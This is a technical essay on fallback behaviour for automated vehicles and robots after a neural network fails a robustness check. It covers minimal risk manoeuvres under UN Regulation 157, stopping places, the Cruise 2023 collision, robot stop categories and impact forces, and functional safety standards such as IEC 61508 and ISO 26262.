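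Slowing down during the wait shortens the total stopping distance. A car that starts at 130 km/h and brakes gently at 1 m/s² for those 10 seconds stops in 396 metres instead of 524.

The limit of 4 m/s² does not apply when a collision is imminent, which under the regulation means that braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. The system must then brake as hard as necessary, up to the car's full braking performance. A criticality limit that held braking to 3 m/s² after a failed robustness check would therefore violate the regulation.

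Regulation 157 contains no robustness check, so a manufacturer would have to fit one into the existing categories. The mildest option would be to lower the system's maximum speed after several failed checks, without involving the driver. The regulation already makes that speed depend on what the sensors can do under current conditions.

If the checks keep failing, the manufacturer could treat this as a system failure. The definition includes the "loss of necessary calculation data for the driving path", and a lane position that the system can no longer rely on arguably counts. The system must then ask the driver to take over immediately, but something has to keep steering for at least another 10 seconds.

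Only a severe failure allows an immediate stop. The manufacturer declares which failures are severe, but the definition covers only those with a very low probability, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. A robustness check that fails several times an hour could not qualify. The waiting time makes sense when the car works and the driver has to put down a phone, but it is much less suitable when the network that steers during the wait caused the takeover request.

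### Steering without the distrusted network

If the car waits 10 seconds at 90 km/h before braking, it has to follow its lane for 328 metres without relying on the network that failed the check. It could use the lane shape that the system stored before the first failed check. With a heading error of half a degree, the car would drift 0.7 metres sideways over the 78 metres of braking, which would keep it just inside its lane if the gap to the line is 0.85 metres. Over the full 328 metres, it would drift 2.9 metres and end up in the next lane. A stored lane shape can therefore support an immediate stop, provided the camera has seen the road that far ahead, but not a stop after a 10-second wait.

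For the longer distance, the car needs a second source of information, such as a laser sensor that detects kerbs and barriers, or a detailed map combined with satellite positioning. BMW's fallback channel has its own sensors for this reason. Many designs also run a second neural network, but this can help less than it seems to.

Suppose each of two networks misjudges the road in one situation out of 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one situation out of a million. But some causes affect both at once. If p is the failure probability of each network and β the share of failures with a common cause, the probability that both fail is roughly

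βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, the probability that both networks fail together is about one in 10,000. The second network still removes nine out of ten failures, but joint failures are 100 times as frequent as they would be if the networks' errors were independent.

Common causes of failure are easy to find in a car. Low sun can blind two cameras that point the same way. Two networks trained on the same recorded drives may both fail to recognize an overturned trailer if none appeared in those drives. A deliberate attack can also mislead more than one network. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that many images altered to mislead one network also misled others, including networks trained on different examples.

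Adding a different type of sensor usually adds more protection than adding a second network that uses the same camera, but it doesn't help if both networks were trained on the same drives and have the same gaps. Engineers can measure how much their failures overlap by running the second network on the scenes where the first failed. If it fails on most of them, it is a poor backup, even if it does well on ordinary roads.

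The fallback can also work with less perception if it performs a simpler maneuver. A car that only has to stop in its lane doesn't need to read traffic signs or predict what a cyclist two lanes away will do.

### Where the car should stop

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres and names the two simplest types "straight stop" and "in-lane stop". The car can also pull over to the shoulder or drive on to a place it has chosen.

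| Stopping place | What the car must still sense | How it must still steer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Its own speed | It holds the wheels straight | It leaves the lane in a bend |
| In its lane | The lane and obstacles ahead | Along the lane | Vehicles from behind hit it |
| On the shoulder | Also the free space beside it and the traffic behind | One or more lane changes | It collides while changing lanes |
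| At a chosen place, such as a car park | Almost everything it needs for normal driving | Along a whole route | It drives for minutes with doubtful perception |

A straight stop is suitable only for straight roads or very low speeds. In a bend with a 400-metre radius, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 90 km/h without steering crosses the lane line after about 26 metres and stops almost 8 metres outside its path. Holding the wheels at their last angle is better as long as the road's curvature stays the same.

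Stopping in the lane shifts much of the risk to other drivers. Suppose the car travels at 130 km/h and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind has to brake at 4.5 m/s² to avoid it, which is manageable. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs more than 10 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. A gentle stop is therefore safer whenever the road ahead is clear.

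The danger continues after the car has stopped. A driver who approaches at 130 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 136 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 86 km/h. At 50 km/h in town, the same driver needs only 33 metres. On a motorway lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, more than 300 drivers have to avoid the car in the 20 minutes help might take to arrive.

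Stopping on the shoulder is usually better than stopping in the lane, but the car may have to change lanes to reach it. Under Regulation 157, the car normally may not begin a lane change in the first 3 seconds of a minimal risk manoeuvre, which gives the traffic behind time to notice the hazard lights. The system should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must still assume that one is approaching just beyond their range.

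This assumption determines how far the car has to see behind it. If v is the car's speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling, the required range in metres is

0.4 · Δv + Δv²/(2 · 3.7) + 0.5 · v.

The first term covers 0.4 seconds before the other driver brakes, the second covers the braking, and the third leaves a gap of half a second. These values apply to a change towards a slower lane or the shoulder, if the car has already been moving sideways for a second when it crosses the line.

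Suppose the car has slowed to 60 km/h on a motorway with a speed limit of 130 km/h. To move into a normal lane, the system has to assume that a vehicle is approaching from behind at 160 km/h, so the sensors must cover 124 metres. For the hard shoulder, the assumed speed is only 80 km/h, and 15 metres are enough. Both distances assume that the car holds its speed during the lane change, and a car that keeps braking needs more. If the long-range rear sensor is faulty, a car next to the shoulder can still pull over, but a car in the fast lane may have to stop where it is.

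China's new national standard, GB 44721:2026, ranks these places more explicitly. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of documents on vehicle rules. If a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe.

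Whether a better place is worth the drive depends on what has failed. Let L be the probability of a crash if the car stops in its lane and waits for help, S the same probability for the safer place, and r the probability of a crash for each second of driving with doubtful perception. Driving on for t seconds reduces the total risk only if

r · t < L − S.

If L is one in 1,000, S is one in 10,000 and r is one in 100,000, the car can drive for up to 90 seconds before the added risk outweighs the benefit. If its perception is ten times less reliable, the limit drops to 9 seconds. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why different failures need different stopping rules. A car with a broken rear window heater can look for a car park, but one whose network has mislabelled the lane for two seconds should stop soon, unless an independent system can steer.

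### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Leaving the traffic lane can also be the wrong choice. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h).

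Cruise said its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the planned fallback was to clear the lane. In November 2023, the company recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after this kind of collision. By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company had paused its driverless service everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

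A collision triggered the fallback, and Cruise did not report that a robustness check was involved. The case is still relevant to robustness checks because the car used its own perception to choose the fallback. If that perception fails a check, the car cannot safely use it to choose between staying put and pulling over. Staying put is the better default after a collision, and the car should move only if something independent of its perception shows that the space around and underneath it is clear.

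Regulation 157's rule that a car must not drive away by itself might not have prevented this, because it applies after a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise's car had just made an emergency stop, and the regulation allows a car to drive off automatically after an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a standstill. A separate provision requires an appropriate response to a collision under national traffic rules, but the system must first recognise what kind of collision it was.

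A stopped car sometimes has to move, for example off a railway crossing. A proposal for the UN's new guidance on driverless vehicles, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers cars that must move after a collision before anyone can verify that the driving system still works. It treats these cases as exceptions and suggests that a road safety agent, such as a police officer, may be permitted to drive the car manually.

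### When a whole fleet stops

Waiting for a remote employee's confirmation was a sensible fallback for a single Waymo car, but it failed during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many cars requested confirmation at once. If most of the fleet's long stops happened at junctions where the traffic lights were out, the fleet made roughly one long stop for every four or five such junctions it crossed.

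The harm from such stops grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose a district has 100 one-way streets with two lanes each, and robotaxis stop in randomly chosen lanes. One stopped car leaves the other lane open. With five stopped cars, there is a 5% chance that two of them block the same street completely. Fifty stopped cars close about five streets on average, which is about 100 times the average for five cars.

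Recovery also takes longer when many cars are stranded at once. If each removal takes half an hour and ten crews are available, clearing 60 cars, about as many as in San Francisco, takes three hours. Blocked streets would also slow the crews down.

A robustness check could easily cause simultaneous stops because all the cars in a fleet usually run the same network. If false alarms are independent and stop each of 1,000 cars once every 1,000 hours, the operator has to deal with an average of one stopped car an hour. A plan based on that average would be inadequate if fog made the check fail in 300 cars within ten minutes. A software update that makes the network slightly less stable under noise can also cause simultaneous stops, even in clear weather.

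Operators can reduce the problem by updating a few cars first and limiting how many drive in one district. The cars could also reserve stopping places so that no two block the same street. Reserving a place requires a data connection, so each car also needs a stopping plan that works without one.

### The UN's global regulation in December 2026

The rules for fully driverless cars are newer and much less detailed about the stop. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a framework for these cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two texts with largely the same content but different legal status.

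The first is a Global Technical Regulation, GTR No. 26. A vote by the forum is enough to establish such a regulation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Each country that has signed the underlying agreement is then expected to begin incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law. A country that decides it cannot must give its reasons in writing. The regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country has incorporated it into law.

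The second is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries can approve a vehicle type and recognise one another's approvals. It is still a draft in December 2026, although much of the coverage in June described it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027. Regulation 157 went through the same process. Its draft went out on 22 July 2020, and it entered into force exactly six months later, according to the United Nations treaty record.

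*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that both texts distinguish driving features that need a person to take over on request from features that do not. If the person is absent or doesn't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition". This term replaces "minimal risk condition" and is more modest, since a car can reduce a risk without minimizing it.

The drafts differ most from Regulation 157 in how a manufacturer demonstrates safety. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs. The drafts set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should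 come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The guidance lists the lane, the shoulder, a place beyond the next motorway exit and the nearest parking spot as possible stopping places.

An amendment from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a deceleration of 4 m/s² to the fallback entries in an annex table of the Global Technical Regulation. The figure matches the target for the minimal risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157.

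SAE International, the engineering organisation that defines the levels of driving automation, objected to draft guidance that distinguished between cars with and without a person on standby in how good a stopping place each needs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argued that both must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules once they have left the conditions they were designed for. A few days later, a further proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) recommended removing an explanation of the differences because the working group had not fully explored them.

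Flexibility about the location is reasonable, since no rule could list every place where a car might break down. But it makes data from the road more important, and the drafts seem to leave a gap in that data. As SAE noted in another comment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. They do not have to report when a car reaches one in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. A car that stops just past a blind bend would count as a successful fallback, and regulators would learn about it only through other reports, for instance if another vehicle hit it.

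A British paper from September 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), collects open questions about how to define the mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what the car must do afterwards. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the rules to spell out that the car falls back to this condition if a person has not properly taken over in the time available.

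Japan wants the next phase to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such a model may not produce separate lane labels for a robustness check to test, so the check would have to compare planned paths or commands instead. The fallback would also have fewer working parts to use. When a separate perception network fails the check, the planning software may still work with data from another sensor, but when the car's only model fails, the car needs a second complete driving system, however simple.

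Another British paper in the GlobalAutoRegs collection distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information while the car keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person controls the car. To address a weakness that the power cut exposed, it raises the possibility of new requirements for what a car must do when expected remote support does not arrive. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance in its voluntary guidance, but a final version is unlikely before the public comment period ends in July 2027.

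## Safe modes in robots

A factory robot arm has no traffic behind it, so it can usually stop where it is. Engineers still have to decide whether its motors stay powered after the stop, and how fast it may move near people when it keeps working. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers both points. ISO (2025) published a new edition of part 1, which covers the robot itself, in February 2025. Part 2, published at the same time, covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the program.

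### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts the power at once, and mechanical brakes stop the joints | Off |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, and the system then cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and then hold it in place | On |

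A category 0 stop works even if the motor control has failed, but each joint stops at its own rate, so the arm can swing away from its planned path. A failed robustness check doesn't affect the motors or their control, so the arm can still brake in a controlled way, and a category 1 or 2 stop is usually better.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so the arm could start moving again by mistake. ISO 10218 therefore includes a safety function called monitored standstill, which checks that the arm stays still and triggers a further stop if it moves. According to the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, a typical use is at workstations where a person feeds in parts by hand. The function also suits a robot whose network occasionally fails a check, since the network can keep processing images while the arm waits.

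An arm that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 40 centimetres before it stops, but less than 5 centimetres if it starts braking at a third of that speed. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the new edition of the safety requirements with the 2011 edition. The additions include safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. For robots without these functions, the manufacturer has to provide stopping measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach. The required measurements now cover category 2 stops as well.

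### Slower when a person comes near

A robot can also keep working at a lower speed. When a person stands beside the arm to program it, the usual limit is 250 millimetres a second. A separate safety function monitors the speed, so the limit does not depend on the program that moves the arm.

Speed and separation monitoring makes the permitted speed depend on the distance to the nearest person. The arm must always be able to stop before that person reaches it. If the arm moves at speed v towards someone who walks at speed w, the required distance is roughly

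S = w(T + v/b) + vT + v²/(2b) + C.

Here T is the time until the brakes respond, b is the deceleration, and C is a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched hand. The first term is the distance the person walks before the arm stops. The next two are the distances the arm covers before and during braking.

The table uses the common assumption that people walk at 1.6 m/s, with T = 0.1 seconds, b = 5 m/s² and C = 0.2 metres.

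| Speed of the arm | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.47 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.60 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.60 m |

If a laser scanner measures the distance between people and the robot arm, a failed robustness check in the camera network does not affect that measurement. Slowing the arm from 2 to 0.5 m/s then lets people come a metre closer before the arm has to stop.

The situation is worse if the network itself locates the person, because after a failed check the system has to assume that the person is walking towards the arm from the last confirmed position. If that position was 2 metres away, the arm must start slowing down from 2 m/s after a quarter of a second and stand still after about one second. Frequent check failures would cause frequent stops, so the separate scanner also saves working time.

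### How hard a moving arm can hit

Under power and force limiting, a robot may touch people during normal work, but its arm has to move slowly enough that a collision stays below set limits for force and pressure. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the permitted speed from a simple model that treats the arm as a moving mass m_R, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring with stiffness k.

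When the arm hits the body part, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment. Conservation of momentum gives the common speed, and the kinetic energy lost up to then is ½μv², where v is the arm's speed before the impact and

μ = m_R · m_H/(m_R + m_H).

The spring stores this energy. A spring under force F holds F²/(2k), so the peak force is

F = v√(μk).

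The peak force is proportional to the speed but only to the square root of the stiffness. It doesn't depend on whether the arm bounces off, because that happens after the peak.

Suppose an arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 2-kilogram tool. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification these limits come from, estimates the arm's effective mass as the load plus half the moving mass, which is 12 kilograms here. It lists the effective mass of a person's forearm as 2 kilograms. Suppose also that the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre.

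| Speed of the arm | Peak force on a free forearm | Peak force on a forearm held against a table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 65 N | 173 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 131 N | 346 N |
| 1 m/s | 262 N | 693 N |
| 2 m/s | 524 N | 1,386 N |

A forearm against a table cannot move away, so the last column treats m_H as infinite, which makes μ equal to the full 12 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's speed formula does not cover this case, and they recommend using an infinite m_H for it.

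The specification allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second as in sustained ones. Suppose the limits for the forearm are 160 newtons for sustained pressure and 320 for a short impact. The robot arm may then hit a free forearm at up to 1.2 m/s. If the forearm could be against the table, the robot arm has to stay below 0.46 m/s to meet the short-impact limit. To keep even the first peak in force below the sustained limit, it would have to stay below 0.23 m/s.

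A lighter robot arm helps much less when the person's forearm is free than when it is trapped. At 1 m/s, halving the arm's effective mass to 6 kilograms lowers the force on a free forearm only from 262 to 245 newtons, but lowers the force on a trapped one from 693 to 490. Padding is more effective. A layer with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre reduces the total stiffness to 8,000 newtons per metre and the force on the free forearm to 117 newtons. The layer has to be thick enough to compress by 1.2 centimetres.

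An arm's safety also depends on its tool. The force limits usually assume that the contact area is no larger than a square centimetre. A screwdriver tip with a tenth of that area reaches the same pressure at a tenth of the force, so the arm may move only a tenth as fast. Because the same arm can be acceptable with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in part 2 of the standard and applies "collaborative" only to a complete application.

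The contact limits are uncertain. They rest largely on a study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition adopted these limits unchanged, although newer studies have measured pain in actual impacts. They also cite experiments in which the rule for the arm's effective mass was often too cautious but missed hazards in some arm positions. The new edition gives the contact limits in an informative annex, so they are guidance, while the annex on separation distance is binding.

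### Why a torque limit does not limit the impact

A criticality limit on the motors restricts how hard they push, but most of the force in an impact comes from the arm's momentum. In the example with the free forearm, the force peaks after 10 milliseconds. A camera that takes 20 images a second may not deliver an image in that time, so the restriction has to be in place before contact.

Suppose the motors can push the tool with no more than P = 50 newtons. When the arm hits a trapped forearm at speed v, the peak force is

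F = P + √(P² + k · m_R · v²).

At 1 m/s, the contact force is 745 newtons. With the motors off it is 693 newtons, and it is still 645 even if the motors push backwards with 50 newtons from the first moment of contact.

Without a separate speed limit, a steady push of 50 newtons accelerates 12 kilograms to 2 m/s within half a metre, and the impact force exceeds 1,300 newtons. The torque limit becomes useful after the impact, when it keeps the arm from pressing on a trapped hand with more than 50 newtons.

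ISO 10218 combines these quantities to define its new Class I for small robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, such a robot has a mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a maximum speed of 250 millimetres a second. The standard requires a lower reliability level for its safety functions than for those of Class II, which includes every other robot. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II.

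### A six-tonne robot that changes controllers

Heavy machines need different responses because even a slow collision can be serious. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) describes a 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot at Tampere University in Finland. It steers by turning the wheels on its two sides at different speeds. On each side, an electric motor drives a hydraulic pump, which powers the wheels.

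A small neural network for each side turns the desired wheel speed into a motor speed. The researchers trained each network on a million pairs of measurements, recorded a thousand times a second. They split the measurements into training and test data at random. Neighbouring measurements are almost identical, so the low test error is weak evidence that the networks will be accurate in new driving conditions.

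The first safety layer compares the measured wheel speed with the desired one. In the combined test, the permitted error in metres per second after t seconds was

0.02 · e^(−0.35t) + 0.02.

The error limit starts at 0.04 and soon settles near 0.02. If the error reaches this limit, the system, which uses a Simplex design, replaces the network with a robust adaptive controller for the rest of the run.

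The adaptive controller needs no model of the machine. With e for the speed error and o for its own, wider error limit, it computes the motor command as

u = −½ke − γθ · e/(o² − e²).

The numbers k and γ are fixed, and θ grows while errors are large. The fraction makes the correction much stronger as the error approaches the limit o. If o is 0.04 m/s, the fraction is about 17 at an error of 0.02 m/s and about 93 at 0.035 m/s. A second safety layer shuts the robot down if the error reaches o.

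Heydari Shahna and Mattila report three runs.

| Controller | Path and duration | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | Circle with a 6-metre radius, 200 s | None | The error stayed within the narrow limit |
| Adaptive controller only | The same circle | Motor command raised by 8% at 130 s | The error stayed within the wide limit |
| Network, then adaptive controller | S-shaped path, 180 s | Motor command raised by 15% at 82 s | The system switched, and the robot recovered by about 84 s |

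The adaptive controller was less accurate than the network. When it drove alone, the wheel speed overshot by about 0.03 m/s at the start and took two to three seconds to settle. In the third run, its error limit settled at about 0.04 m/s, twice the network's. The robot could finish its path, but less accurately for the rest of the run.

The test favored the fallback more than the description suggests. During operation, the network receives only the desired speed, not the measured one, so it cannot correct an error. The left wheels were moving at roughly 0.15 m/s when the disturbance began, so a 15% increase would add about 0.022 m/s, just above the limit of 0.02 m/s. The network was therefore almost certain to fail, while any controller that uses the measured speed could have reduced the error. A fairer comparison would give the network a simple speed correction too.

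None of the reported runs triggered the shutdown, so there is no evidence of how the machine behaves when it loses its motor commands on a slope. Both layers also use the same speed measurement, so neither reacts if the sensor reads the desired speed while the wheels turn faster.

The stability proof assumes that the disturbance stays below some finite limit, and it shows that the error measure shrinks towards a level that depends on this limit. Some error can therefore remain, and the proof does not show that it is small enough for a robot that works next to a wall or a person.

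### Machines that cannot simply switch off

Without power, a wheeled robot on level ground at least stays upright, but a humanoid robot falls. If the humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 530 joules, compared with 6 joules for the arm in the collision example moving at 1 m/s. A category 0 stop would therefore replace a doubtful movement with a much more dangerous fall.

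A four-legged robot can often lower its body to the ground and then cut the power, which amounts to a category 1 stop. The robot needs its balance controller for another second or two, so the controller should use joint and motion sensors rather than the camera network that failed the check. On a staircase, the robot may have to walk to a landing first. A two-legged robot needs even more control to sit or kneel, and its recoverable set shrinks if safe mode also weakens its motors.

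Drones are a clearer example of why safe mode should not limit commands towards zero. A drone that switches off its rotors at a height of 20 metres hits the ground two seconds later at almost 20 m/s. If safe mode instead limits thrust to 80% of what the drone needs to hover, the drone still hits the ground at about 9 m/s. The limiter must allow at least enough thrust to support the drone's weight. A descent from 20 metres at 1 m/s takes 20 seconds, during which the drone must stay level and avoid landing on someone.

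Robot arms have a similar problem when they hold something. A suction gripper drops its load when it loses vacuum, and a part that falls from 1.5 metres hits the floor at 5.4 m/s in just over half a second. A spring-closed gripper keeps its grip without power, but that can also be wrong, for example if it has closed on a person's finger.

Brakes can also keep a person trapped. If the robot arm has pressed 4 millimetres into a forearm with the stiffness from the earlier example, the force is 160 newtons, and it persists if the brakes lock the arm there. Moving the arm back a few millimetres would remove the force. Hartmann and colleagues note that the new edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a robot to hold a safe position when the power fails. The standard also has a section on moving the robot without drive power, which matters for freeing a trapped person.

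ISO is working on a separate standard for robots that need active control to keep their balance. BSI says it was proposed because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of their mobility. The standard for service robots does not apply in factories.

The project, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) record *ISO/WD 25785-1*. The German institute DIN started a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. A committee draft normally has to pass a wider international vote before publication, and its requirements can still change.

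The draft standard covers legged and wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not apply to drones, road vehicles or robots in homes. A second part is meant to cover installing these robots in a workplace. Because the standard is still a draft, manufacturers of warehouse humanoids do not yet have a finished standard for how a robot should stop without falling on someone.

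### What a robot should do after its network fails

Many newer robots use a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "pour the water", into arm movements. A certificate for one image is weak evidence that the task will succeed, because an error may develop over many seconds. A monitor that tracks the whole attempt is more useful, but the robot still needs a way to respond when the monitor raises an alarm.

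The right response depends on the task. Monitored standstill is fine if the arm is holding an empty cup above a table. If it is pouring from a jug, the water keeps running while the arm stands still, so the arm has to turn the jug upright first. Telling the same network to "put the jug down" would rely on the component that has just failed. The arm could instead retrace its last few recorded joint positions without using the images. It should move slowly and with limited force, since a person may have moved into its path.

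Römer and colleagues reported figures for how well their monitor detects failures, but whether such a monitor improves the robot's work also depends on recovery after the alarm. If a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts without a monitor, then at their detection rate of 91% and false-alarm rate of 35%, the monitor interrupts 28 attempts that would have succeeded and about 18 that would have failed. If the robot can start again after every interruption and succeeds in 80% of these new attempts, it completes 89 tasks. If half of the failing attempts have already broken the object or pushed it out of reach, the total falls to 82, a gain of only two tasks for 46 interruptions.

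Stopping early may prevent damage even if the robot completes no more tasks. To measure this, researchers would have to run the test with and without letting the monitor interrupt the robot, and record what the robot broke, dropped or touched in each case. They would also have to count the harm from unnecessary stops, such as a half-lifted box slipping from the gripper.

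## What safety standards require of a fallback

A successful test run shows that a fallback can work. Before selling a driverless car or a factory robot, a manufacturer also has to show that the fallback works often enough and in every situation the machine can get into. Safety standards describe the evidence required. Most are voluntary, but regulators and customers often expect manufacturers to follow them.

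### What a manufacturer has to show

For the lane-following car, the argument for a fallback depends on four claims.

1. The monitor detects enough of the network's dangerous outputs, early enough for a response.
2. The switch works every time the monitor triggers it.
3. The safe mode is safe in every state from which the car can enter it.
4. No single fault disables both the network and its fallback.

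Showing that the monitor is reliable takes a lot of data. If a monitor detects 299 dangerous outputs out of 299, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, because a monitor that missed 1% would catch all 299 only 5% of the time. A car whose network produces one dangerous output every 100 hours would have to drive for about 30,000 hours to produce that many. Engineers therefore have to provoke most of the failures in simulation, and the result holds only if real failures resemble the simulated ones.

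The switch is easier to test. Engineers can cut the monitor's power, delay its messages or freeze the driving computer, and check that the steering motor receives a safe command each time.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the requirement on the safe mode as a formula, using an automatic emergency brake as their example:

EB(S) ⊆ S.

S is the set of states known to be safe. The formula means that if emergency braking starts in any of these states, the car stays within the set. A single exception disproves the claim. A safe mode that limits sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² fails this test in the earlier 400-metre bend at 90 km/h. Engineers could raise the limit or keep the car below 72 km/h in such bends from the start.

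To rule out faults that could disable both the network and the fallback, engineers list everything the two share. In the car, this could be a power supply, a processor, a camera or a software update. The steering motor is easy to overlook, but if the network and the fallback use the same one, neither can steer when it breaks.

Rueß and Burton explain that older safety engineering methods do not fit AI well because they rely on a responsible person as the last resort, predictable machine behaviour and well-defined surroundings. Certification also requires a correct and complete specification before operation. A network that drives a car without a human driver meets none of these conditions, while a simple limiter meets two, because its behaviour is predictable and its specification can be written on one page.

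### Safe states and integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It distinguishes a machine from its safety functions, which bring the machine into a safe state or keep it there. By its definition, some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the machine. A drone in a controlled descent can therefore be in a safe state, even though it would crash without power.

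The standard assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that a machine needs more than once a year, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.00001 (10⁻⁵) |
| SIL 2 | 0.000001 (10⁻⁶) |
| SIL 3 | 0.0000001 (10⁻⁷) |
| SIL 4 | 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸) |

These rates apply to random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out. Software does not wear out, so the standard prescribes development methods for it, stricter at each level, instead of a failure rate. When a network labels a pedestrian as road surface, the error fits neither category, because the chip works and the program runs as written.

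The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A neural network that chooses between fallbacks would therefore be hard to justify, while a state machine with a few fixed conditions fits the standard well.

The third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is close to publication. Its software part reached the final draft stage in June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC, the draft hardware part adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. Both matter for a robustness check because it is a diagnostic function and shares many parts with the network it tests.

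ISO 26262 adapts these ideas to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that injury could happen, and how well the people involved could prevent it.

If a wrong steering command at motorway speed could kill someone, and the car is often on motorways, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is D when no driver can intervene. It drops to B if nearly every driver could easily correct the error. Limits like those in openpilot, which leave an attentive driver time to react, can therefore lower the requirement as well as the risk, but this reasoning doesn't apply to driverless cars.

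ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode without unreasonable risk after a failure. If the car cannot reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, it needs an emergency operation that keeps the risk acceptable until it does. For example, a car that must brake for eight seconds to come to a stop needs emergency operation throughout the braking.

The 2018 second edition of ISO 26262 still applies in December 2026. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training company Omnex, puts the third edition's draft for international vote at the end of 2027 and its publication in the second quarter of 2028. DIN's project listing *Road vehicles* includes a planned number for one part of that draft. UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reports plans to adapt the software part to machine learning.

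### When a simple fallback can carry the requirement

Engineers have no established way to show that a large neural network meets ASIL D. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (ISO 26262-9, 2018) lets them instead split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which then has to meet a lower level. They can also assign ASIL D to one element, such as a limiter, and develop the other, such as the network, under ordinary quality management.

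Each element must still satisfy the original safety requirement by itself. If the car must never accelerate sideways at more than 2.5 m/s², a limiter on a separate board can enforce that limit alone, whatever the network commands.

The same limiter cannot meet a requirement that the car never hit a pedestrian, because it can block a dangerous command but cannot supply a braking command that the network failed to give. The fallback then needs its own pedestrian detection, which has to meet level D. A laser sensor with fixed rules is easier to analyse than a camera network, but nobody can write down in advance what every pedestrian looks like to a laser. The method therefore works much better against dangerous commands than against missing ones.

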